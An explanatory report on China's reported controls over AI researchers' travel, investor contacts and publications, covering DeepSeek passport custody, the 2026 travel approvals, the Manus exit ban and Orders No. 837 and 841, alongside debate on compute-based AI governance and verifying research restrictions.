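# China's controls on AI researchers' travel, contacts and publications, and what democracies can do

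## Why governments might control AI researchers, and what an enforcement advantage would mean

Controls on AI researchers are rules or unwritten instructions that limit where people who build artificial intelligence may travel, whom they may work with and what they may publish. China has for years held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned firms (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before they go abroad. Democracies also restrict researchers, but by other means. The United States relies largely on export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign persons. Taiwan and South Korea limit what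 some engineers with sensitive knowledge may do.

Some people who study AI governance think governments may one day have to slow or halt dangerous AI research. A state that already controls its scientists' travel might find this easier than a state whose courts protect travel and publication. The comparison is easy to get wrong, partly because a government can control its researchers for reasons unrelated to danger.

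### From chips to people

Many plans for governing advanced AI start with hardware. Building AI systems takes computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and skilled people to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute is a particularly good place for governments to intervene. A large training run often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses enough power for outsiders to detect it. Sellers can withhold chips, officials can count chips and measure their output, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making them. Nobody can restrict access to an algorithm in the same way, because copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.

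*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that shows how a chip-based regime would work and where people could evade it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that regards such AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

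Algorithmic progress would weaken limits on computation over time, because it reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. Their two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so a capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> after about 4.2 years (log 100 divided by log 3), and anyone could then train it without seeking approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times a year, which would mean reaching the lower threshold in about two and a half to six and a half years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a direct estimate with a median of about tenfold a year, or two years to the lower threshold, but it uses little data and describes its method as quite unreliable. At any of these rates,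 inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to restrict the research itself.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested whether a government could slow that research by rationing chips. The study covered 36 innovations used in two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated from the original papers how much computation each innovation's experiments used and how much hardware they ran on. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that American-led chip export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

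That result needs some care because Barnett, who belongs to the same institute as Scher, counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. The hardware used to develop new innovations has also roughly doubled each year, and if the trend holds, the median innovation will need around 1,000 H100s by 2028. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges the result more directly. It attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help mainly in large training runs: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. The attribution involves extrapolation, but if it holds, a researcher with eight chips may invent a valuable method and still need a large data centre to get much out of it, so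 chips would remain a strong point of control.

Steven Byrnes takes the other extreme position in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects language models to stall and a different kind of AI, closer to the learning algorithm of the human brain, to overtake them. Training it from scratch might take about one gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then do it, and knowing the location of every large data centre would help only marginally. This is a guess, and Byrnes says he is in the minority. He estimates that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance see language models as the path to superintelligence. If capable AI needs no rare equipment, governments have little left to control except researchers, their contacts and their publications. But Byrnes thinks regulation of people who play with toy models and post the results online is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

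The feasibility of such control depends heavily on how many people it would have to cover. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. A ministry could keep a list of the relevant group, which Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts at thousands or tens of thousands of people.

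The list may also go out of date. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research, and once they are good enough at it, a secret project would need computing power but no human experts. If so, controls on people would matter most during the limited period when good algorithms are cheap to develop and humans still develop them.

### Three aims for one set of tools

A government may restrict researchers to keep know-how from rivals, to stop dangerous work at home, or to carry out an international agreement. Discussions of China often conflate these aims, but a restriction that serves one can fail to help another, or harm it.

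Press reports say China's travel approvals are meant to keep know-how from rivals. Bloomberg Law describes them as a way to safeguard Chinese technology and catch up with the United States. The approvals don't make the research safer, because researchers who cannot leave carry on with their work, which is presumably what the government wants.

To stop dangerous work at home, officials have to decide which work is dangerous and then gain access to the organisations that do it. China has begun to describe the dangers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document that two Chinese technical bodies released in September 2025. The framework covers criminal misuse of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter), help with nuclear, biological and chemical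 weapons, and loss of human control over AI. The paper finds that China has made binding AI rules so far mainly to control politically sensitive content, so strict rules are poor evidence that the state is restraining catastrophic risks.

Under an international agreement, other governments must also be able to check that the restrictions hold. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids countries to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. It also lets the United States and China interview each other's researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher's later paper lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, from whistleblower channels to official review of research before publication. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use such methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

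A travel ban may serve one of the three aims by keeping a researcher's knowledge in the country, but it does not stop dangerous work at home. Under an agreement it could do real damage, because the people most likely to know about a secret project are those whose passports the state is holding. Scher and colleagues recognized this problem, and their draft forbids restricting whistleblowers' movement in retaliation and requires countries to offer them asylum and safe-conduct travel documents.

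Prepublication review has similarly mixed effects. A national censor who blocks a paper keeps the method from foreign competitors, but the laboratory that wrote it can still use the method. The block also removes evidence that foreign inspectors would want. Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency systematically collect open scientific literature, and Scher suggests the same practice for AI. An international reviewer looking for prohibited research and a national reviewer guarding secrets might want opposite things done with the same manuscript.

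### What an enforcement advantage would consist of

Authoritarian states are said to have an enforcement advantage, meaning that they are better able than democracies to make researchers and firms obey limits on AI work. This claim is too vague to test unless it is split into legal authority, speed, reach into private firms and actual compliance, each of which can be compared across countries.

Legal authority is the easiest to examine. One can check whether a published rule lets an official stop a named person from leaving, publishing or working on a subject, on what grounds the official may act, and whether a court can reverse the decision. Democracies already have some authority of this kind. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default even when a private person produces it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of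 1951, which lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose their own inventions.

Speed is the time between a decision and its effect at the border or in the laboratory, including any delay for appeals. Reach into private firms is whether officials can get a company the state does not own to apply a restriction to its own staff, and whether they need a contract, a licence or a court order to do it. Such reach matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because so much of the leading work happens in private companies.

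Actual compliance is the share of people under a restriction who obey it, in private as well as in public. It matters most and is the hardest to observe, since a cancelled trip or an abandoned experiment usually leaves no public trace. Scher informally estimates that criminalising frontier AI research under an agreement would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The reasoning is that most people and companies obey the law for ordinary reasons, including fear of punishment and loss of investment. If that is roughly right, any government with a credible law would stop most of the research, and an authoritarian government could have an advantage only in reducing what remained.

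Researchers could also help violate an agreement by obeying their own government. Scher's list of likely violators begins with secret projects run by states.

A government can have some of the four parts without the others. An official's phone call may reach a private firm within the hour but have no identifiable legal basis, and a broad statute may go unused for years. Evidence of one part is therefore weak evidence of the others.

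### The Chinese bodies behind the controls

The reports of travel approvals mention only "relevant authorities", which could cover several bodies. The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues national regulations and the major development plans, such as the 2025 AI+ initiative to spread AI through the economy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the leadership gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT appeared, but that the role was never announced and outsiders cannot tell how well the coordination works.

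The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, data and AI. It has led the writing and enforcement of the country's binding AI rules, which include compulsory registration of models and testing before release. The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls. The Ministry of State Security is the foreign intelligence service, and Sheehan notes that it has a role in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

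Political power lies with the Chinese Communist Party, which directs these bodies through commissions above them and party committees inside them. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of one such commission, whose chair, Cai Qi, is chief of staff to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Sheehan describes parts of this account as informed speculation, because the internal politics are hard to see from outside. Restrictions on researchers can be hard to trace because the body named on a rule may not have made the decision, and instructions sent through party channels may never be published.

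### Grades of evidence

The evidence about these controls varies widely in quality, and published law is the firmest. China's State Council regulation on outbound investment, Order No. 837, has been in force since 1 July 2026. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, quotes a translation in which the regulation restricts "dispatching technical personnel across borders". The text shows what officials may do, but not how often they do it or to whom.

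An official statement is good evidence of a government's position and of any facts the government concedes. In October 2026 the US Department of Defense announced that certain universities had dealt with their ties to foreign institutions on its "1286 list", which includes many Chinese research bodies. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026) carries the reply from China's Commerce Ministry. The reply shows that Beijing objects, but it doesn't settle whether the American measures are discriminatory. American officials' descriptions of Chinese conduct call for the same caution.

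Company statements can settle narrow facts, such as whether a deal has closed or an employee has left. But a firm that depends on a government's goodwill has reason to say little about that government's instructions, so its silence is almost no evidence of whether it received any.

Anonymous press sources are the weakest grade of evidence, and much of what outsiders know about the travel approvals comes from them. Bloomberg's May 2026 account cites people familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named because the subject is sensitive. Their reason is believable, and the account may well be accurate. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) relayed it for Reuters the same day and added that the agency could not immediately verify it. Nusca's article in Fortune also draws on Bloomberg, so all three reports rely on one set of sources.

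## Travel approvals and limits on contacts at DeepSeek, Alibaba and other firms

Reported controls on researchers at China's private AI companies tightened in steps between early 2025 and September 2026. Most of the evidence comes from four press reports, one by the Wall Street Journal, one by the technology news site The Information and two by Bloomberg. All four rely on unnamed people, and the controls they describe vary widely in strength. Researchers who are advised not to travel can still go. A requirement to report a trip only keeps officials informed, while a requirement to get approval lets them refuse it. Passport custody, in which an employer or agency keeps the researcher's passport, makes a refusal hard to defy.

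### Advice to avoid the United States

Around 1 March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. There was no official ban, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the eastern province where DeepSeek's parent company is based. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, officials were discouraging executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, from travelling to the United States and its allies unless absolutely necessary.

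Those who did go had to report their plans before leaving and brief the authorities when they returned. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* describes the briefing as a detailed report on contacts. Although the advice on travel was mild, researchers who expect to account for each meeting have a reason to hold fewer of them. Foreign colleagues who know about the briefing also have a reason to say less.

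Officials reportedly feared that experts would give away information about China's progress, or that the United States would detain an executive as leverage in negotiations. Canada had already arrested a senior Chinese executive, Meng Wanzhou of the telecoms company Huawei, at American request in 2018. Warning travellers about the risk of detention also protects them, and many governments issue similar warnings. But that risk does not explain why travellers who have come home safely should have to describe the people they met.

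Neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office, the government's press office, immediately answered Reuters' questions about the report. GZERO Media notes that Xi Jinping had met leading AI figures a few weeks earlier and urged them to keep a "sense of national duty". That public appeal is consistent with the private warnings but doesn't confirm them.

### Passports at DeepSeek

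DeepSeek, which is owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason through problems in steps. Two months later, The Information described the company as something like a closely guarded national treasure. Three people familiar with DeepSeek said its executives had recently barred some of its model developers from traveling abroad freely. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster that relayed the story, said High-Flyer was holding the passports of key employees, mostly in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval.

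The reports don't establish who decided on the travel restrictions. The Information says company executives forbade the travel. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it was unclear whether the rule came from management or the authorities. Other reports omit this uncertainty. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* opens by saying that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, and two sentences later says that High-Flyer did. Both could be true if the company was acting on an official order, but the article offers no evidence of one.

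DeepSeek had its own reasons to keep its staff in China. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, later told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that American companies were offering salaries "in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars". An employer facing such offers might well use any means of keeping staff that it thinks it can get away with. If officials asked for the restriction, the episode would show that the state can intervene in a private firm. If DeepSeek acted alone, it is mainly evidence that the company was worried about losing staff.

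The number of employees affected is also unknown. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and High-Flyer about 200, according to The Decoder, so even a rule covering everyone at both companies would have involved only a few hundred passports.

The Decoder contrasts the restrictions with DeepSeek's image as a champion of open AI, but a company can publish its models and still worry about losing the people who know how to make the next one. An open-weight release includes the finished parameters but leaves out much of what the staff learned in making them, such as which experiments failed and how they prepared the data.

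### Investors and recruiters

The March 2025 report gives better evidence of state involvement in DeepSeek's contacts than in its travel rules. Two people, separate from the three who described the travel limits, told The Information that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before letting them meet the company's leaders in person.

An ordinary investment review examines a proposed deal, but in this case officials reportedly decided who could have a first meeting with the founders. That is a broader power, because people who present themselves as investors can learn a lot from a meeting even if they never invest. NDTV goes further, saying the government had a direct role in deciding who could invest. The Information's wording supports only a weaker claim, although someone who cannot meet the founders is unlikely to become a shareholder.

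DeepSeek later took outside money, in a round that set a record for first-time financing by a Chinese technology start-up. Fortune (2026) names three of the backers, all Chinese: the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of Beijing's main vehicles for financing the sector. One would expect Chinese backers if officials were choosing the investors, but a company with DeepSeek's standing at home might have picked the same ones itself.

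By April 2026, controls on who could invest in AI firms had reportedly spread well beyond one company and one province. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the NDRC and several other bodies told leading AI firms to reject American capital without prior clearance. It names the start-ups Moonshot AI and StepFun, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

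Noqta's *China Limits Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at DeepSeek, Alibaba* (2026) also mentions a warning to headhunters not to poach DeepSeek's staff. Such a warning would take little effort and be effective, since employees would hear about fewer offers and need not know about the warning. But Noqta mostly repeats other outlets' reporting, and the claim needs better support before anyone relies on it.

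### Approval before each trip

The travel approvals at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms came to light on 26 May 2026. According to Bloomberg's full article, which ThePrint republished as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), some private-sector AI engineers had for some time been required to report their travel plans, but had not necessarily needed approval. Government agencies then told a mix of start-up founders, researchers and executives that they needed approval to travel.

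Bloomberg faxed questions to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which did not reply. The fact that Bloomberg contacted this ministry doesn't show that it is one of the unnamed agencies or that it keeps the list. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't reply to Bloomberg or to separate questions from Information Age.

Bloomberg's sources said that officials decide who goes on the list by assessing how important each person is to the country, not by seniority or employer alone. A junior engineer with an unusual skill may therefore need permission to travel when the head of the department does not, and neither can predict this from a job title. A rule tied to posts is more predictable, since anyone who takes a senior job at a state bank can expect to hand over a passport. Individual assessment is a sensible way to protect know-how if the assessors understand the work, but it also gives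 them a great deal of discretion.

Several outlets then reported more than Bloomberg had. The Next Web says Bloomberg reported that top researchers at a range of private companies had to surrender their passports to their employers, but Bloomberg's article mentions passports only in connection with state-owned enterprises. Noqta repeats the passport claim. The Next Web also dates the first DeepSeek restrictions to "earlier this year", meaning 2026, although The Information had reported them in March 2025. The Next Web or Noqta may have had another source that it didn't name, but so far DeepSeek is the only private AI firm for which there is evidence of passport custody, while the evidence for Alibaba and the others is of travel approval.

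The motive for the travel plan is uncertain. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University told Information Age that China might be protecting a position it had already built, as well as trying to catch up with the United States. The timing also suggested a link to Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that Meta had agreed to buy. The authorities had reportedly barred two of its co-founders from leaving China, but Bloomberg's sources said the travel plan wasn't necessarily linked to that case.

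### Spouses and children

Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now also needed government approval, even for a short trip abroad. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary of the Bloomberg report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that officials regard these executives' work as a matter of national security. Government departments had been explaining wider restrictions to founders of well-known start-ups and heads of companies in strategic fields such as AI, according to the same summary. Several people had already received notices of the family requirement, which is also reported in *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026), from the American edition of a South Korean business daily.

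The chip executives are an addition too, since the May report was about AI staff.

Bloomberg reported that the measures did not completely ban travel by the listed people or their relatives, and that it was unclear whether the same rule applied to every listed person's family. Some headlines left out these caveats. Bloomberg's sources also said that Beijing planned to add more people to the list over time.

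Most spouses and children know nothing about training a language model, so the stated aim of stopping leaks poorly explains why the rule was extended to family members. In *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, also for Newtalk, 吳 (2026) reports outside speculation that the real purpose is to stop whole families from fleeing together. This is plausible, because an executive who attends a conference in Vancouver while the children are at school in Hangzhou has a strong reason to come back. If officials think this way, the family rule might even make them more willing to approve business trips.

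吳 also says that Order No. 841, the State Council's regulation on exit and entry, provided a legal basis for the extension. The regulation took effect on 15 September, and Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) describes it as barring citizens from leaving if officials consider them a potential threat to national technology security. But 黃 says the relevant rule concerns people who have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules. A relative's holiday breaks neither, so the connection to family approvals is doubtful.

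The number of outlets that carried the September story adds little evidence that it is true. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), published by a South Korean news site, relied on Bloomberg, as did the Herald's American edition and both Newtalk writers. The May and September reports are consistent with each other, which is some evidence for them, but they came from one news organisation and may share sources. None of these accounts cites a named Chinese official confirming the approvals.

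### What is old and what is new

China restricted the travel of important people long before it had an AI industry. Besides academics and state-firm executives, the older limits covered nuclear scientists and Communist Party officials at state-owned enterprises, according to Bloomberg's May article. The family rule also has precedents, since the older restrictions sometimes extended to relatives, according to 吳 and 헤럴드경제 미주판.

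The older system worked mainly through employers. State-owned companies and public universities answer to the government, and they can hold employees' passports and make handing them over a condition of the job. People who joined knew roughly what they were accepting. But much of China's best AI talent emerged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mostly at large technology companies and private start-ups, so a rule for state employees would have missed most of the people the government now seems to care about.

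Listing individuals, the main change described in the 2026 reports, closes that gap. A researcher at a private company can now face the sort of control that once came with a state job. The change also gives officials more work, because they have to identify important researchers in companies they do not run, inform them, update the list as they change jobs, and answer their requests to travel. The Next Web remarks that such curbs are easier to impose than to enforce, especially if they grow from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers. It gives no source for the larger number.

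### What outsiders do not know

Nobody has published the number of people on the list. Bloomberg said in May that it was unclear how broadly the curbs would apply, what level of seniority they would cover, or which roles officials might add. A list of fifty people would cover the founders and chief scientists of the leading laboratories but not ordinary researchers, while a list of five thousand would affect careers across the industry.

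The refusal rate matters just as much. Travel approval adds little to the old reporting duty if officials approve nearly every request within a few days, but it comes close to an exit ban if they refuse most trips to the United States. Even the refusal rate would understate the effect, because it would leave out everyone who decided not to ask. The accounts of the 2026 rules give no figures for requests or refusals and describe no individual researcher whose trip officials refused.

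The criteria for the list are unknown beyond a general notion of importance to the country. Someone who moves from model training to an ordinary management job might come off the list after a year, or never. The reports don't say whether people can see their assessments, whether officials must give reasons for refusing travel, or whether anyone can appeal. The Next Web calls the surrender of passports, in practice, an exit ban without judicial review. That may be right, but the article cites no case in which a researcher tried to challenge such a ban.

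It is also unclear whether border officers have the names of listed researchers. If they do, they can stop a listed researcher who never asked for permission. Otherwise, anyone who still has a passport can board the plane, and compliance depends on what the traveller expects to happen afterwards to their job, company or relatives who stayed behind.

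## The Manus case and the exit rules that followed

In March 2026, two months before Bloomberg reported the travel approvals at Alibaba and DeepSeek, Chinese officials reportedly told two founders of the AI company Manus that they could not leave China. Border officers enforce exit bans like this one, so a passport and an employer's consent would not have helped the founders. The State Council then issued two regulations relevant to such cases. Order No. 837 limits how Chinese investors may move technology abroad, including through their staff. Order No. 841 lets ministries keep people in the country for breaking technology-control rules.

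### A Chinese start-up moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports without step-by-step instructions. Its developer, the start-up Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The company launched Manus in March 2025 and rebranded it as a Singapore company that summer, laying off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

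Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion. By the time the deal closed on 29 December 2025, Manus's headquarters, operations and founders were in Singapore. According to *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again* (Mandal, 2026), the company had moved to find international investors and customers and a corporate structure better suited to working globally.

Some people call such moves "Singapore-washing". AFP describes this as leaving China to take advantage of looser rules, and reports that Beijing has been cracking down on it (eNCA, 2026). Mandal thinks the phrase understates the ordinary business reasons for moving. A company can have both motives, and a regulator in Beijing may not care much about either if the engineers and their methods end up with an American owner.

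### The founders' exit ban

China's Commerce Ministry said in January 2026 that it would assess and investigate the purchase, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). In March the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign direct investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. The Manila Times' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country as it reviews sale* (2026) adds, from the same Financial Times report, that the two could still travel within China.

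The next day a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the ban. Its spokesperson, Lin Jian, said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). That is not a denial, and the foreign ministry might well not know what the planning agency had told two businesspeople. Still, the reports of the ban rely on anonymous sources.

Both founders were based in Singapore, where Chinese border officers have no power. The ban worked because they were in Beijing when officials imposed it. Other founders who have moved abroad may now hesitate to accept such a summons, although anyone with relatives or a business in China would find it hard to refuse.

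Press accounts of the ban do not identify the law behind it. Neither of the new regulations was in force, which leaves the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012. Article 12, in the English version in China Daily's *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), bars several groups from leaving, including criminal suspects, people with unsettled civil cases whom a court has ordered to stay, and people without valid documents. The fifth item covers anyone who "may endanger national security or interests", if a competent department under the State Council so decides.

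This fifth item is the most likely basis for the Manus ban. It requires no offence or court order and sets no time limit. Officials reportedly asked about a possible breach of investment rules, but Article 12 does not list that as a separate ground.

### Undoing a finished deal

In April the NDRC ordered the parties to "withdraw the acquisition", on national security grounds according to ChinaTechNews. The March questions about investment rules may have been part of the same process, since many governments screen foreign purchases for security risks. Mandal writes that the regulators had focused on the company's technology, intellectual property and talent, but the press accounts do not explain what harm the regulators expected. Meta had earlier told AFP that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law". Singapore's government did not back the company. Caixin summarized its position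 in July as being that the affair had broken no local law and that Singapore respected other countries' security concerns.

The deal had closed four months before the order, so the companies had to separate what they had already begun to combine. Meta cut Manus and its staff off from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Mandal dates the split to May. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since Meta took over. It attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world" but did not name them.

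On 1 September, Manus announced that it was an independent company again, run by Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao. Caixin, citing people in the market, reports that Tencent, ZhenFund, Sequoia China and other earlier shareholders bought it back from Meta for $2 billion. That is roughly what Meta had paid, but Manus was probably worth much more by then. Mandal cites a report that its annualised revenue had grown from about $100 million when Meta bought it to between $400 million and $500 million in June.

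The unwinding therefore appears complete in ownership and management. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban, and that Xiao had told employees of plans to return to Singapore soon. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* and RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) relayed this report. Neither Manus nor the Chinese government appears to have confirmed publicly that the two founders can leave.

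The timing suggests that officials used the ban partly as leverage. Investigators often want the people they are questioning to stay within reach, which could explain a ban in March but not why it continued after the NDRC made its decision in April. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, regulators told Manus that its operations would not suffer once it had separated from Meta, and the plan to lift the ban emerged in the same week that Manus announced the separation. On this reading, restricting the founders' travel helped Beijing reverse the sale of a Singapore company to an American one, which a Chinese order alone might not have achieved.

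### How Order No. 837 reaches people

Premier Li Qiang signed Order No. 837 on 5 May 2026, about a week after the Manus order. The date comes from a translated interview with officials, Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026). Drafting a regulation takes longer than a week, so this one is very unlikely to have originated with the Manus case.

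The order governs outbound investment, meaning investment from mainland China in businesses or assets elsewhere. Xie, Huang and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that it applies to individual residents as well as companies. It also sets up a security review for such investments and, as Mandal notes, gives regulators a formal basis for reversing some overseas transactions after they have closed.

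Article 13 is the part that affects engineers. China bans the export of some controlled technology and requires permission to export the rest. The article forbids investors to export either kind unlawfully. It lists four ways of doing so through people: sending technical staff across borders, organising people to work in another country, giving technical guidance remotely, and arranging cross-border training. Xie and colleagues describe these as disguised exports that are common in outbound investment, and take the list as a sign that regulators know the practice well.

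The article restricts the transfer of controlled technology, and it restricts travel only as a means of transfer. An engineer who flies to Singapore to install ordinary office software for a subsidiary transfers no controlled technology. If the same engineer spends the week teaching the subsidiary's staff a prohibited technique, the trip is unlawful even though no file or machine has crossed the border. A video call from Hangzhou could be unlawful for the same reason. A university researcher who gives a talk abroad probably falls outside Order No. 837 if no investment is involved, although other export rules may still apply.

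The penalties fall mainly on the investment. Officials can order an investor to sell the shares or assets, confiscate illegal gains, impose a fine of up to 10% of the sum invested and forbid further outbound investment for one to three years. Executives and other people directly responsible face fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000. A fine that size would not trouble the founder of a company worth $2 billion, but an exit ban would, and Order No. 841 provides for one. Chen, Duan and Xie (2026), also of Han Kun, describe the exit rule in *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* as a means of enforcing the controls on technology exports.

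Both orders depend on what the state counts as controlled technology, and for AI that list is still changing. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of which concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. In published answers to reporters, the Commerce Ministry said that AI-driven generation of malicious code, for example, would be prohibited and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be restricted. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export, and it proposes to leave out anything already public through open-source release or academic papers. A researcher would then be fairly safe presenting published work abroad, but might be at risk when discussing the team's current work afterwards.

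The ministries also imposed an interim registration requirement, effective immediately. Until the revised catalogue is final, exporters must register before they export any listed technology, and must determine for themselves whether their technology is listed. Registration applies when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China, which is close to what happened when Meta bought Manus. It is untested whether failing to register could lead to an exit ban, but the wording of Order No. 841 seems broad enough to allow one.

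### Order No. 841, article by article

The State Council published Order No. 841 on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. The English summary on the government's website, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), says little about how the order affects engineers. It focuses on safety alerts for tourists and mentions only that the order "refines restrictive measures". Officials from the three responsible agencies were more direct in a Chinese-language interview with Xinhua, where they said the problems behind the order included people who leave in breach of the rules and then illegally transfer technology abroad.

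The official Chinese text has 19 articles, many of them about visa agents and foreign visitors. Three matter most for AI researchers.

Article 3 requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons for their trips. When officials check a traveller's identity and reasons, they may ask questions and demand documents, materials and "electronic data", and the traveller must cooperate. Chen, Duan and Xie note that such checks had not covered electronic data before. The article does not define the term or say whether officials may search a whole phone or laptop. It names no penalty for refusing, but under the 2012 law a person who refuses border inspection is not allowed to leave.

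Anyone who gives false information may be refused a travel document or stopped from leaving. A researcher who describes a trip as a holiday and then visits a foreign laboratory therefore runs that risk, even if no controlled technology changes hands. Whoever writes an invitation letter must also vouch for its contents. Under Article 11, a false letter can cost an individual up to 10,000 yuan and an organisation up to 50,000.

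Article 4 contains three new grounds for an exit ban. The table sets them beside the older security ground in the 2012 law.

| Provision | Whom it covers | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 law, Article 12, item 5 | People who may endanger national security or interests | Departments under the State Council | None stated |
| Order No. 841, Article 4, paragraph 1 | People who have served administrative detention for fraudulently obtaining travel documents or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
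| Order No. 841, Article 4, paragraph 2 | People whose unlawful acts abroad endanger national security and interests | Departments under the State Council, or a provincial government after embassies or other bodies have verified the facts | Six months to three years from the return to China |
| Order No. 841, Article 4, paragraph 3 | People who break export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Commerce Ministry and other departments under the State Council | None stated |

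The third paragraph, the technology clause, sets two conditions. A person must have broken a rule, and the breach must be one that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security", as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Officials do not have to show that harm occurred or was likely.

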